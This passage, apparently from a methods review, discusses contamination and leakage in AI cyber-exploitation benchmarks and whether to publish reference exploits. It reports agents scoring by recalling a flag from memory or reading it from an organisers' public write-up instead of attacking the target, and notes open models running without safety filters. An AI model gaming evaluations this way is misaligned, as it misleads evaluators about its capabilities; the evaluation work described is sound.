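The main experiment by Dozono and colleagues compares 100 vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects with 35 from Teamscale, a commercial product whose 1.7 million lines of code have never been public, so it does not rely on dates. It tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each vulnerability, the models received the files that developers later changed to fix it and had to name the methods (individual routines) that needed fixing. Naming at least one correct method counted as a success.

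On average, 56% of the models' reports were correct on the open-source code, compared with 34% on the private Teamscale code. The F1 score, which combines this accuracy with the share of real flaws found, fell by an average of about 20 percentage points. All five models did worse on Teamscale, and the fall in accuracy was statistically significant for four of them.

All 35 private vulnerabilities come from one program, Teamscale, which may just be hard to analyse. The researchers acknowledge this and present the work as a case study. The results for different kinds of flaw suggest that something besides the flaws being private affected the scores. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.45 on access-control flaws but rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67, on injection flaws, in which a program mistakes an attacker's input for a command. General contamination should have made both scores fall, although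 with only 10 private injection flaws the rise may be chance.

The two access-control groups may not have been very similar either. All 46 open-source examples were path traversal flaws. The 25 from Teamscale had no standard labels, and the researchers sorted them into the same broad category themselves. If some involved the product's own rules about who may see what, they would have been harder to spot from a few files.

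Even a clean result from this experiment would not show why a model did better on open-source code. The model might have read the fix, which would be contamination in the usual sense, or it might know the project's structure and habits without having seen anything about the flaw. That familiarity is useful to a real attacker, who often targets open-source software, but it would not carry over to private code. The experiment also tested only whether models could locate flaws, so it provides no direct evidence about building exploits.

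### Renaming the code

Another approach is to keep the task but disguise it. An early study, *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025), used five exercises from SEED Labs, a widely available set of security lessons. The researchers renamed variables and functions with labels such as "var1" and "function1", which left the vulnerability intact. A program built on GPT-4o then guided each of five models through up to 15 rounds of improving its exploit, and the researchers counted the errors that would have stopped the resulting exploit from working.

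Some models produced working exploits for two of the original exercises, format strings and race conditions, but none succeeded on any renamed version. Dolphin-Mistral, a small open model without safety training, did best on the originals but made far more errors after the renaming, so the researchers suspected that its training data included SEED Labs material.

The study also gives the main alternative explanation, that meaningful names make code easier to understand. A reader can guess what a function called "check_password" does, but not one called "function7". Renaming would slow human programmers down too. The study used five exercises, and its models include GPT-4o and others of only 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but people still use renaming to test for memorisation.

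Renaming can also miss contamination, because a model may recognise a program by its structure and recall the attack whatever the names are. Evaluators could improve the test by also renaming tasks from after the model's training cutoff. The model cannot have memorised those tasks, so any fall in its score on them shows how much losing the names hurts performance. Only a larger fall on the older tasks would suggest memorisation. Using new names that are as informative as the originals would also help separate memorisation from the effect of losing useful names.

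### Adding the answers on purpose

Researchers who train the model themselves can come close to the ideal experiment by deliberately putting some of the test items into the training data and measuring how much the score rises. *BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) includes an injection experiment of this kind in a study of systems that classify vulnerabilities from public databases.

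Their method has two parts. The first looks for overlap between the training and test records by searching for near-duplicates, filtering out standard wording and scoring similarity, and then adjusts the weight of the overlapping records. The second applies statistical tests to the system's answers to find patterns that would be unlikely if a system with that accuracy were really reasoning. The researchers report that overlap raised performance and that the advantage disappeared on records that did not overlap. They also report that, with properly managed data, an older type of machine-learning system beat a combination of five neural networks by more than 13 percentage points.

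The advantage disappeared on non-overlapping records, which is much better evidence than a gap between two different benchmarks because the researchers knew what was in the training data. People who test Claude or GPT models cannot search the training data for near-duplicates, so they would have to rely on the second part of the method, the analysis of outputs. The size of the effect in a classifier is also a poor guide to its size in an agent. Classifying a database entry takes a single short answer, but an exploit takes many steps, and remembering the first one might help a great deal or not at all.

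### Tracing individual flags

These comparisons all produce averages and cannot show which successes were genuine. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined individual attempts instead. They ran six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 contest challenges from four public benchmarks. The agents recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts.

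The software CTF-Abacus goes through the record of each attempt in order. It finds the first action that exploits the target and the first place where the flag appears. If the exploit comes first and the flag then comes from the target, the success counts as genuine. If the target reveals the flag without any exploit, the software records the flag as exposed. It also records flags that came from an outside source. When a flag first appears in the model's own reasoning, people read the record and decide whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.

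| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share of 1,056 |
|---|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| It worked the flag out by reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target exposed the flag without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| It remembered the flag or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other | 3 | 0.3% |

Only 17 flags came from memory or an outside source, and the human readers attributed 9 of those to memory. Badly built challenges that left the flag in plain view caused nearly nine times as many false successes, so a benchmark maker who checked only for contamination would have missed the larger source of error.

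In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine. After several failures, it wrote that the challenge was well known and produced the correct flag from memory, which is training contamination. In another attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target either, so it found the flag in a write-up in the contest organisers' public repository, which is run-time leakage. Ordinary scoring would have counted both as successful attacks. Neither agent had a working target, which suggests that broken tasks should be among the first places to look for leaks.

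The classifications depend on judgement. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, labelled every attempt separately. Security researchers then checked 92 attempts without seeing the labels, and agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine successes and 86.7% of those for cases where a flag appeared without an attack. A keyword search for suspicious commands could not separate the two groups, since it matched 28.2% of the genuine successes and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command may be legitimate analysis in one attempt and a way to read an exposed flag in another, and only the surrounding steps show which.

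The 1.6% figure is a lower limit on the effect of leaked solutions. If an agent remembers a complete write-up and carries out each step against the target, CTF-Abacus counts the success as genuine, because the exploit comes before the flag and the flag comes from the target. This could explain why Milner and colleagues found so few leaks when old challenges in *CTFusion* had more than double the success rate of live ones, though the two studies also used different models and challenges.

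The blind spot is most serious for benchmarks like ExploitGym, where the flags are new, so an agent can benefit only from remembering a method, and its record will then show a real attack. Transcript review, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses to find cheating, may still reveal hints of recall. The agent might name the CVE before examining the code, or choose the right memory layout without testing any others. A skilled agent could also do these things by guessing well, so the reviewer needs to know how often that agent does them on vulnerabilities with no published exploit.

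## Choosing tasks whose solutions the model cannot have seen

Reading transcripts for signs of recall is slow and often inconclusive. Benchmark makers can avoid some of that work by choosing tasks whose solutions were unpublished when the developer trained the model. They can wait for new vulnerabilities, move old ones into different code, or plant flaws of their own. Live contests like those in *CTFusion* also provide unseen tasks, but only until participants publish their write-ups.

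### Vulnerabilities disclosed after the cutoff

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Once a vulnerability is public, it is an N-day. Many devices still lack the patch at that point, and Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that attackers can use the patch itself to find the bug.

N-Day-Bench, from Winfunc Research, uses only vulnerabilities that became public after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs. According to AI Beat (2026), Winfunc scans 1,000 entries in GitHub's security advisory database for each monthly run and keeps those that meet its quality criteria, which left 47 in April 2026. Every model looks for the same vulnerabilities under the same conditions, so each vulnerability must have become public after the latest of the models' cutoffs.

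GPT-5.4 came first in the April 13 run with a score of 83.93, followed by GLM-5.1 (80.13), Claude Opus 4.6 (79.95) and Kimi K2.5 (77.18). Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 68.50. AI Beat calls GPT-5.4's lead of about four points meaningful, but 47 cases are probably too few to support that. If each case were marked right or wrong, a score of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The benchmark doesn't yet include code without a vulnerability, so the scores don't measure how often a model reports flaws that aren't there.

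Fresh N-days protect against training contamination only until developers release models with later cutoffs, so the makers repeat the selection every month. They also publish the models' full transcripts, so old cases can become training material. Keeping this schedule for an exploitation benchmark would be labor-intensive. At the 5 to 24 hours per vulnerability that Yan reports for CVE-Bench, 47 new cases a month would take roughly 235 to 1,130 hours.

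*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use dates in this way. It tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including websites, container software and Python packages. Eleven of them became public after GPT-4's cutoff of November 6, 2023. The agent received a description of each flaw and had five attempts to exploit it. It exploited all four older vulnerabilities and nine of the 11 newer ones. The paper attributes one failure to a website that the agent could not navigate and suggests that a description in Chinese may have caused the other, so neither seems to have much to do with the date.

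Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15, although it identified the right flaw in a third of cases. The researchers report that it identified 55.6% of the newer flaws, which matches 5 out of 9 but no whole number out of 11, so they may have left two out. Either way, the agent did better on the newer flaws, whereas memorised advisories should have helped it more on the older ones.

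The agent could also search the web, however, and somebody may have published an exploit for some of these flaws before the test.

Anyone reusing a set of vulnerabilities labeled "zero-day" for a benchmark still has to check when each one became public. The term usually means that the software's maintainers don't know about the flaw, but *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a follow-up study that applies it to 15 vulnerabilities because the agent did not know about them ahead of time.

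### Why a cutoff date is a weak boundary

A model's stated cutoff may describe only most of its pre-training data, and developers can add newer text in later stages such as fine-tuning. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* measures cutoffs by asking a model about time-sensitive events, scoring each answer from 0 to 2, and looking for dates at which the scores drop sharply. It often found several partial cutoffs in one model, and the stated dates frequently differed from the measured ones by months or even years. If the real cutoff is later than the stated one, some supposedly unseen tasks may have been in the training data. The test could still miss a small batch of recent exploits that a developer added during fine-tuning, because its questions are about general events.

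The publication date of a CVE can also be misleading, because developers usually commit the fix before the CVE is published. *PoCEvolve* found this pattern. Two of the 11 "new" vulnerabilities that Fang and colleagues used, CVE-2023-41334 and CVE-2023-51653, were published in March and February 2024 but have 2023 numbers. The year in a CVE number is normally the year it was reserved, so somebody probably knew about both flaws at least seven weeks before publication. A patch or discussion may have been public before GPT-4's cutoff.

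GitHub's advisory database, which N-Day-Bench uses, adds another delay. According to Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others*, GitHub reviewed 95% of the advisories that project maintainers created on its site within five days of publication. For advisories imported from the National Vulnerability Database, the share was 78%, and review often took weeks. Benchmark makers who go by the review date will treat some flaws as newer than they are. It is safer to use the earliest public trace, such as the commit that fixed the bug or a message on a developers' mailing list, and to leave a few months between that date and the model's training cutoff.

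A new vulnerability can also closely resemble an old one. Five of the 15 flaws in the GPT-4 study are cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker use a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. Many older examples exist, and a new flaw may be a slight variation on one of them, perhaps because the first fix was incomplete. The published exploit for the old flaw may then need only small changes. To check for this, benchmark makers can look for earlier vulnerabilities in the same part of the program and try the old exploits on the new task.

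### How a dated task set ages

All 15 vulnerabilities in the GPT-4 study were public by March 18, 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a training cutoff of October 2024, and its version name is dated February 19, 2025. So within a year, a set chosen mostly to be new to GPT-4 had no unseen tasks left for a newer model. The table also includes CyberGym, whose newest vulnerability dates from April 2025, and ExploitBench, whose 41 bugs, according to Epoch AI, were all reported in 2024 or later.

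| Task set | Newer than GPT-4's cutoff (November 2023) | Newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (October 2024) | Newer than Claude Opus 4.6's (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 study | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| CyberGym | No published count | 88 of 1,507 | 0 of 1,507 |
| ExploitBench | All 41 | Only bugs from after October 2024 | Only bugs from after May 2025 |

As a benchmark ages, newer models gain an advantage because their training data may include its solutions. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 vulnerabilities that were new to it. If a later model exploited all 11, the improvement could come from greater skill or from two years of published exploits. To keep comparisons fair, evaluators can report how many tasks postdate each model's cutoff and score those tasks separately. They also need to add new tasks faster than newer models' cutoffs overtake the old ones.

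### Moving old flaws into different code

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, altered old vulnerabilities so that the published fixes would no longer work. Their benchmark asks agents to repair flaws, but a similar method could produce exploitation tasks. They built each task in four steps:

1. They reversed the developers' patch, which gave them a code change that puts the flaw back.
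2. They searched the project's history for the newest version that would still accept this change, and inserted the flaw there.
3. They renamed variables, restructured loops and made other changes around the flaw that leave the program's behaviour the same.
4. They repaired anything this broke and wrote a reference patch by hand.

The result is 213 tasks from 32 projects written in C or C++.

An experiment on SEC-bench, an older set of 300 repair tasks, motivated PatchBench's choice of tasks whose solutions the models could not have seen. The experiment scored how closely each patch resembled the developers' own, comparing the changed lines and the structure of the nearby code, and counted close matches as memorised. On average, 25% of the patches from three leading agents were close matches. When the same models received only the vulnerable code, without the full project or any way to test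 a patch, the figure was 11%. On PatchBench, it was nearly zero.

These figures don't measure how much the models remembered. There may be only a few sensible ways to add a missing length check, so an agent that understands the bug can arrive at the developers' patch on its own. This is more likely because the agent can read the whole project and test patches. But PatchBench contains only bugs whose fix is outside the functions named in the crash report, which makes it harder to find the same fix independently. Shen and colleagues did not run the same comparison on bugs from after the models' cutoffs, which would have helped separate memory from understanding.

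OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of PatchBench tasks, which suggests that memorised patches may not have mattered much. If Codex had needed remembered patches to pass SEC-bench, its success rate should have fallen on PatchBench. However, the two benchmarks use different bugs, and stopping a single crash is easy enough that the comparison could miss a real effect. Codex solved only 59.2% of PatchBench under stricter checks, but those checks also reject patches that leave related crashes or break normal behaviour, so the lower figure is not evidence of contamination.

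PatchBench keeps each flaw in a newer version of the same program, so a model may still know the project and its history. Moving the flaw into another program would hide more. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) lists ZeroDayBench, a set of 22 tasks based on real CVEs, among the benchmarks with inserted flaws, a category that includes CVEs transplanted into new repositories. The practice of putting old bugs into newer code predates AI agents. Shen and colleagues cite Magma, a fuzzer benchmark that did this.

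For an exploitation benchmark, the old exploit is useful evidence but doesn't prove that the flaw can still be exploited after it is moved to a new program. The new program may arrange its memory differently or contain an extra check, so the benchmark's makers have to adapt the exploit and run it again. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that later models can train on the tasks once they are published. They propose repeating the process with newly discovered bugs, although each repetition adds manual work.

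### Planting new flaws in real programs

Benchmark makers can also write the vulnerabilities themselves. The largest example is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered automated systems that had to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The scored challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities in code from 24 projects. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers wrote most of these vulnerabilities by hand to avoid contamination, basing them on old N-days (publicly disclosed vulnerabilities).

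No advisory, patch or write-up exists for a planted flaw until the benchmark's makers publish one. The makers know exactly where the flaw is, and they can prove the task is solvable by writing an exploit. But the original program is usually public, so an agent with internet access could download it, compare the two versions and find the planted lines in seconds. A model that remembers the original code might notice the difference even without the download. Blocking the network prevents the download, and rewriting other parts of the program makes the planted lines stand out less.

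The AIxCC results show how much such a comparison can help. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the organisers gave the systems a recent code change to check. The teams found 22 vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing missed, 15 of them in these challenges. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the language models' ability to reason about the changed lines.

Tasks stay secret only until their makers release them. The AIxCC organisers are publishing theirs, and Shen and colleagues cite a later study by the winning team, which reports that general-purpose agents with the best models now repair the final's vulnerabilities well. The models have probably improved, but any model trained after the release may also have seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own tests of repair agents by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ends ten months before the final.

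Writing flaws by hand takes expert time, and Shen and colleagues consider it too expensive to extend to many projects. Their method produced about five times as many C and C++ tasks as the 40 in the AIxCC final.

### Keeping part of the set private

CWE-bench combines planted flaws with a held-out set. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built 250 tasks covering 185 types of software flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, published 100 and kept 150 private. For each task, they took an open-source project with a real CVE, added new vulnerabilities, and wrote exploits for the new flaws and tests of the program's normal functions. They tell the agent what the system does and what threats it faces, but not what is wrong with it. The agent has an hour to find and fix the flaws, without internet access. A patch passes only if it blocks the exploits and keeps the program working. They also checked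 that the published fix for the original CVE does not pass, so an agent can't succeed by recalling it.

Eleven agents each had four attempts at every task. The table shows average success rates for the four leading models and the two whose rates differed most between the sets.

| Model | Public (100 tasks) | Held-out (150 tasks) | Public minus held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.2% | 67.0% | +0.2 |
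| Muse Wonder | 64.8% | 67.0% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.8% | 63.2% | +4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.8% | 64.5% | −0.7 |
| Hy4 Preview | 52.0% | 44.2% | +7.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 41.5% | 47.8% | −6.3 |

Across all 11 models, public and private scores differed by an average of 2.7 points, regardless of direction. Six models did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones. This is roughly what one would expect if neither set had leaked. Both sets were new when the researchers ran the tests, so the comparison is most useful as a baseline. If a future model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, it may have trained on them, especially since the release includes the reference patches and 4,400 recorded attempts.

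A small leak would also be hard to detect. Hy4 Preview has a baseline gap of 7.8 points, presumably without any leak, so a similar gap in a later model would be weak evidence of one. The sets also contain different mixes of flaws. The public set has 16 of the 28 tasks on cryptography and secrets, which were among the easiest, but only 4 of the 25 on input validation. Comparing results within each type of flaw would be fairer, though the groups would be small.

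Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write that the held-out flaws cannot appear in training data, which is true only as long as everyone who handles the tasks keeps them private. Whenever the agents work on a task, they send code to the model's developer through its online service, so the benchmark's makers also depend on the developer not to train on those requests. Agreements about data retention, or running the model on the evaluator's own computers, would reduce this risk.

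A private set is also harder for outsiders to check. OpenZeppelin could read EVMbench's tasks, so it was able to show that at least four of the vulnerabilities were unexploitable. With CWE-bench, outsiders can inspect the 100 public tasks and judge the makers' methods from them, but they have to trust the makers about the other 150. Private reference exploits are harder to check for the same reason.

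### Realism against secrecy

Each source of tasks gives up something different.

| Source | Resemblance to natural flaws | Known solution | What the model may have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New N-day | It is a natural flaw | Only if somebody has written an exploit | The program, an early patch and similar bugs |
| Old flaw in different code | A natural flaw in altered surroundings | The old exploit, which may need rebuilding | The old flaw, its patch and its exploit |
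| Planted flaw | Depends on the author | Yes, if the makers write an exploit with it | The program without the flaw |

AIxCC shows how planted flaws can become artificial. Some were backdoors marked with a "flag" string, as in a hacking contest, and a system could fix them just by deleting the marked code. Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary fuzzers three times on the final's challenges, for up to six hours per test program, and found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. The projects all belong to OSS-Fuzz, and a natural flaw this easy to find would rarely survive in code that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years. Such a flaw would be more realistic in newly added code, and the organisers meant some of the easy flaws to test repair rather than discovery. Still, a high score on such tasks is weak evidence that a system can find flaws that fuzzers miss.

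The two benchmarks also contain different mixes of flaws. N-Day-Bench draws on reported vulnerabilities, including many ordinary database and file-access flaws, although it filters out about 95% of the advisories, which may change the mix. CWE-bench aims for breadth, and many of its 185 types of flaw are rare in practice, so its average score is a poor estimate of how an agent would do on the next hundred reported vulnerabilities.

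Zero-days are both natural and unseen. The AIxCC teams found 25 of them in the competition's software, beyond the flaws the organisers had planted. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes three unknown vulnerabilities that the company's system flagged while it was extending its tests to more realistic programs. Two were in the Git hosting program Soft Serve and one was in the JavaScript engine QuickJS. But a benchmark maker can't responsibly keep a zero-day secret for use as a test, because the people who run the software would remain exposed. Irregular reported all three and worked with the maintainers on immediate fixes. The vulnerabilities then became N-days, so whether they could serve as unseen tasks depended on the next model's training cutoff.

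It makes sense for an exploitation benchmark to include both planted flaws and fresh N-days and to report their scores separately. The makers have tested exploits for the planted flaws, so those scores show what an agent can do when a solution certainly exists. The N-day scores show whether that skill carries over to flaws that nobody designed as a test. A much lower score on the N-days would be hard to interpret, though, because some of them may have no working exploit.

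## Deciding whether to write, publish or withhold reference exploits

A reference exploit proves that a task can be solved, but it also reveals a solution to anyone who reads it. Benchmark makers therefore have to decide whether to write reference exploits and, if so, who may read them.

### Four possible policies

If outsiders have never seen a benchmark's exploits, they may assume that its makers are hiding them. The makers may not have any. At least four policies are possible for each task:

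- The makers have no exploit. They have nothing to leak, but if no agent solves the task, nobody knows whether a solution exists.
- The makers have an exploit and keep it private. They know that the task is solvable, and everyone else has to trust them.
- The makers publish the exploit but encrypt it or mark it with a canary string, which helps AI developers keep it out of their training data. Outsiders can still check the task.
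- The makers publish the exploit openly. Anyone can check the task, and any program that collects web pages for training can pick up the answer.

Benchmark makers decide separately what to give the agent during the test. Those who publish an exploit on a website still leave it out of the agent's folder, and they can also leave out exploits that other people have published. This reduces run-time leakage as long as the agent can't fetch the exploits from the internet, but it doesn't reduce training contamination.

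### What five benchmarks do

ExploitGym has reference exploits for only some of its tasks. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that the benchmark "lacks ground-truth exploits for every task due to the extreme difficulty of exploitation". They add that this "helps mitigate data-contamination concerns, since complete solutions are not broadly available". The first quotation could be read to mean that no task has a reference exploit, but the kernelCTF tasks do.

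Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) chose the most open policy for *BountyBench*. They released all their code and the logs of the agents' attempts. The benchmark uses 40 bug bounties, which are vulnerabilities that an organisation paid somebody to report, from 25 software systems, and the researchers wrote an exploit for each one. For example, one flaw lets a user of the AI development platform Lunary delete someone else's project. The exploit attempts the deletion, and a separate program checks whether the project is gone, which should happen only in the vulnerable version and not in the patched one. Automated tests confirm that each exploit works in the environment the agents use.

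Several of the same researchers had built Cybench, the set of 40 contest challenges. Zhang and colleagues describe Cybench as open source and credit it with the idea that outsiders should be able to verify each task.

Zhang and colleagues call their own tasks "verified and verifiable". They contrast them with the tasks in CVE-Bench, which its makers verified but outsiders can't easily confirm are solvable. Yan's guide reports that CVE-Bench has reference exploits, so the most likely explanation is that its makers keep most or all of them private. Neither account gives the makers' reasons, and Zhang and colleagues built a competing benchmark.

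*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, October 2026) introduces WebExploitGym, a benchmark built to test an AI system of the same name that writes exploits for web applications. Of the benchmark's 25 vulnerabilities, 14 had a public exploit and 11 did not. The researchers gave the system the facts in each advisory but withheld the public exploits. It exploited 10 of the 25, including four of the 11 that had no public exploit. The other seven still have no known exploit. The researchers promise to release their code, results and data soon, but do not say whether this will include the four new exploits.

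| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference exploits | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 898 | For the kernelCTF tasks, but not for every task | The kernelCTF exploits were already public |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Yes | Apparently private, since outsiders cannot easily check the tasks |
| BountyBench | 40 bounties | One for each bounty | Open, with logs of the agents' attempts |
| Cybench | 40 | Yes, and human teams solved every task | Open |
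| WebExploitGym | 25 | 14 public ones, plus four that ULYSSES wrote | Makers promise a release |

### How canary strings work

A canary string is a long random identifier, such as 32 hexadecimal characters, that benchmark makers put in every file, usually with a request not to train on the contents. There are 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible strings of that length, so the same one will almost certainly never appear elsewhere by chance. A developer who honours the request searches the training data for the string and removes every file that contains it.

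The string can also help detect contamination after training. An evaluator can give the model the first half and ask for the rest. A model that was not exposed to the string has about one chance in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of guessing the other 16 characters. An evaluator with access to the probabilities the model assigns to text can run a more sensitive test, which is to generate 999 random strings in the same format and check whether the model assigns the real string a higher probability than any of them. A model with no exposure to the string would pass this check about once in 1,000 tests.

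A positive result shows that the string was in the model's training data, perhaps on a page that quoted it without the exploit. A negative result is less informative, because the model may not have memorized a string that appeared only once, or the developer may have deleted the string and trained on the rest of the file.

A canary string works only if the developer cooperates, because it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. Even a cooperative developer can miss some copies. If a blogger reposts the exploit without the string, the filter won't catch that copy. Developers also split long files into pieces for training, and a filter that runs after the split may remove only the piece that contains the string. If ExploitGym added a canary string to its copies of the kernelCTF exploits, the originals in Google's public repository would still lack it, so the filter would miss them.

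Synthetic training data causes a similar problem. When a model generates examples from write-ups, as in Cyber-Zero, the examples can include a solution but not its canary string, so developers need to filter the write-ups first.

### Encrypting a published exploit

Encryption keeps automated collectors from reading an exploit even if the model developer makes no effort to exclude it. But benchmark makers often want other researchers to have easy access, so they may publish the password alongside the file. Anyone can then decrypt the exploit and repost it, and an agent with internet access may be able to decrypt it during a test. Makers can instead give the password only to people they approve, but then the exploit is private in practice, and outsiders must again rely on others to check it.

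Makers who keep exploits private can still prove later that they had them when the benchmark came out, by publishing a cryptographic hash of each exploit file with the benchmark. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Changing one character of the exploit changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the exploit. When the makers eventually release the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the file contains a working exploit.

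### Reasons to keep exploits private

The main reason to withhold reference exploits is contamination. BountyBench's first results were fairly safe from it. Eight agents together detected vulnerabilities worth $9,700 in bounties, and $7,920 of that came from bounties disclosed after the relevant model's knowledge cutoff, so memorised reports can't explain most of the total. Newer models don't have this protection, and they may also have trained on the benchmark's own exploits.

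Publishing a reference exploit can contaminate a task more than the already public bounty report did. Zhang and colleagues found that the reports often left out steps and were hard to turn into working programs. Their exploits supply those steps and run in the same environment as the test, so an agent that remembers one doesn't have to adapt it, as it might with an ordinary public exploit.

Publishing reference exploits can also weaken tests of patching. BountyBench checks an agent's patch by running the reference exploit against it. A model that knows the exploit could block that attack and leave the underlying flaw in place. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that patches may pass without fully fixing the vulnerability, and suggest that more exploits for each flaw would increase confidence. Keeping some of those exploits private would make it harder for a model to pass by blocking only the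 attacks it knows.

The second concern is misuse, because many people are slow to install patches. Zhang and colleagues defend open release, arguing that offensive tools also help defenders, that similar work is already public, that regulators need evidence, and that other researchers must be able to reproduce results. The argument about similar work is persuasive when somebody has already published an exploit for the same flaw, but much weaker for the four vulnerabilities for which ULYSSES wrote the first known exploit. Oke and colleagues reported every generated exploit to the software's maintainers, which helps them assess the flaw but doesn't protect users who haven't updated.

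A published exploit would give people something that GPT-5.5 doesn't provide to ordinary customers. In the ExploitGym experiments, OpenAI's default safety filters blocked every exploitation attempt by the model under the standard prompt. Open models weaken this argument for withholding exploits because users can run them without the developer's filters. ULYSSES used one such model, GLM-5, to plan its attacks.

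The work needed to write exploits is a better explanation for why some are missing than for why others are kept secret. At CVE-Bench's rate of 5 to 24 hours per task, writing exploits for 898 tasks would take one person about 4,500 to 21,500 hours, or roughly 2 to 11 years of full-time work. Kernel and browser exploits probably take longer than the web exploits behind that estimate. The effort does give benchmark makers who finish a set a reason to keep it private, because replacing leaked tasks would mean repeating much of the work.

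Agents can now write some reference exploits. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task across the whole benchmark. It exploited 120 vulnerabilities, which comes to about $260 per working exploit. That is cheap compared with days of an expert's time. However, agents can only provide reference exploits for tasks they can already solve, and benchmark makers most need them for tasks that every agent fails.

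### Reasons to let outsiders run the exploits

A published exploit helps other researchers tell a weak agent from a broken installation. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier contest benchmarks included broken tasks that nobody could solve. A task can also break later, when somebody rebuilds it with a different compiler or a newer library. If the reference exploit still works on a researcher's copy, the researcher can rule out a broken target as the cause of the agent's failure.

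Benchmark makers could offer a simpler check that confirms the software versions and that the program responds. This would catch many faults without revealing the attack. But a small change in memory layout can stop an exploit from working while the program still behaves normally, so the check would miss some installations where the task is unsolvable.

Allowing outside audits is a stronger reason to publish. A public, working exploit would have settled each of OpenZeppelin's four disputes with EVMbench. Auditors can also find faults in the exploit. It might rely on a different flaw from the one in the task description, or use a password that the agent never receives. The benchmark's makers could overlook either problem because the exploit would still work when they tested it.

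An independent auditor could run private exploits under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. Readers would then not have to rely solely on the makers' claims, though they would have to trust the auditor, and each additional person with a copy would increase the risk of a leak. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a benchmark that developers use in release decisions, particularly if the auditor runs the exploits on the makers' computers and never takes a copy away.

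Publishing the exploits also lets outsiders verify that the tasks are solvable. The makers can verify this with private exploits, so they can delay publication. They could publish hashes of the exploits when the benchmark comes out, keep the exploits private while the tasks count towards scores, and release them when they retire the tasks. Outsiders could then check every task, but they might discover an invalid one only after a developer had used the score to decide whether a model was safe to release.

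### What secrecy cannot protect

Withholding a benchmark's own exploit has little effect if another exploit for the same vulnerability is already public, as with the kernelCTF tasks and 14 of the 25 tasks in WebExploitGym. Oke and colleagues argue that public exploits give the agent no advantage, but their account of the dates is inconsistent. They write in one place that all the vulnerabilities were disclosed after the models' training cutoffs, and in another that they chose models whose cutoffs came after disclosure. They probably meant the first, since they also describe the dates as a control for memorisation.

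Even that version is hard to confirm. It requires every model to have a training cutoff before February 2025, when the oldest vulnerability in the set became public, and the researchers do not list the cutoffs. Another vulnerability, in the photo gallery PhotoShow, has a disclosure date of December 2025 but a CVE number from 2023, which suggests some information about it may have been public much earlier. The agent also receives each CVE number, which could help a model recall an exploit it saw in training.

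Once a benchmark's tasks are public, people outside the team can also solve them and post exploits, and the makers can't prevent it. Research papers sometimes include such exploits. To illustrate their method, Oke and colleagues print a complete exploit that ULYSSES wrote for a flaw in rConfig, a program for managing network devices. The official advisory had no exploit or steps for reproducing the attack. If a later model's training data includes the paper, it includes the answer to one of WebExploitGym's 25 tasks.

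Transcripts of successful attempts are a larger source of leaks, because they usually contain the finished exploit and the steps leading to it. Agents have solved 239 of ExploitGym's tasks at least once, so each of those tasks now has a working exploit. For most models, two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, also received the full transcript and exploit files of each success. Keeping those exploits out of training data therefore depends partly on how both companies handle data from their services.

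Failed attempts can also be sensitive. Wang and colleagues warn that skilled attackers could turn an agent's partial exploit into a complete one. If an agent finds a previously unknown vulnerability, they plan to withhold the material until a patch is available or the standard 90-day disclosure period has passed. The delay protects users temporarily but does not keep the solution out of later training data.

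Benchmark makers could remove the exploit and the important commands from a transcript before publishing it, but other researchers need those details to check how the agent succeeded, as CTF-Abacus does. Makers could instead let approved reviewers read the full transcripts privately and publish only the result and a short description.

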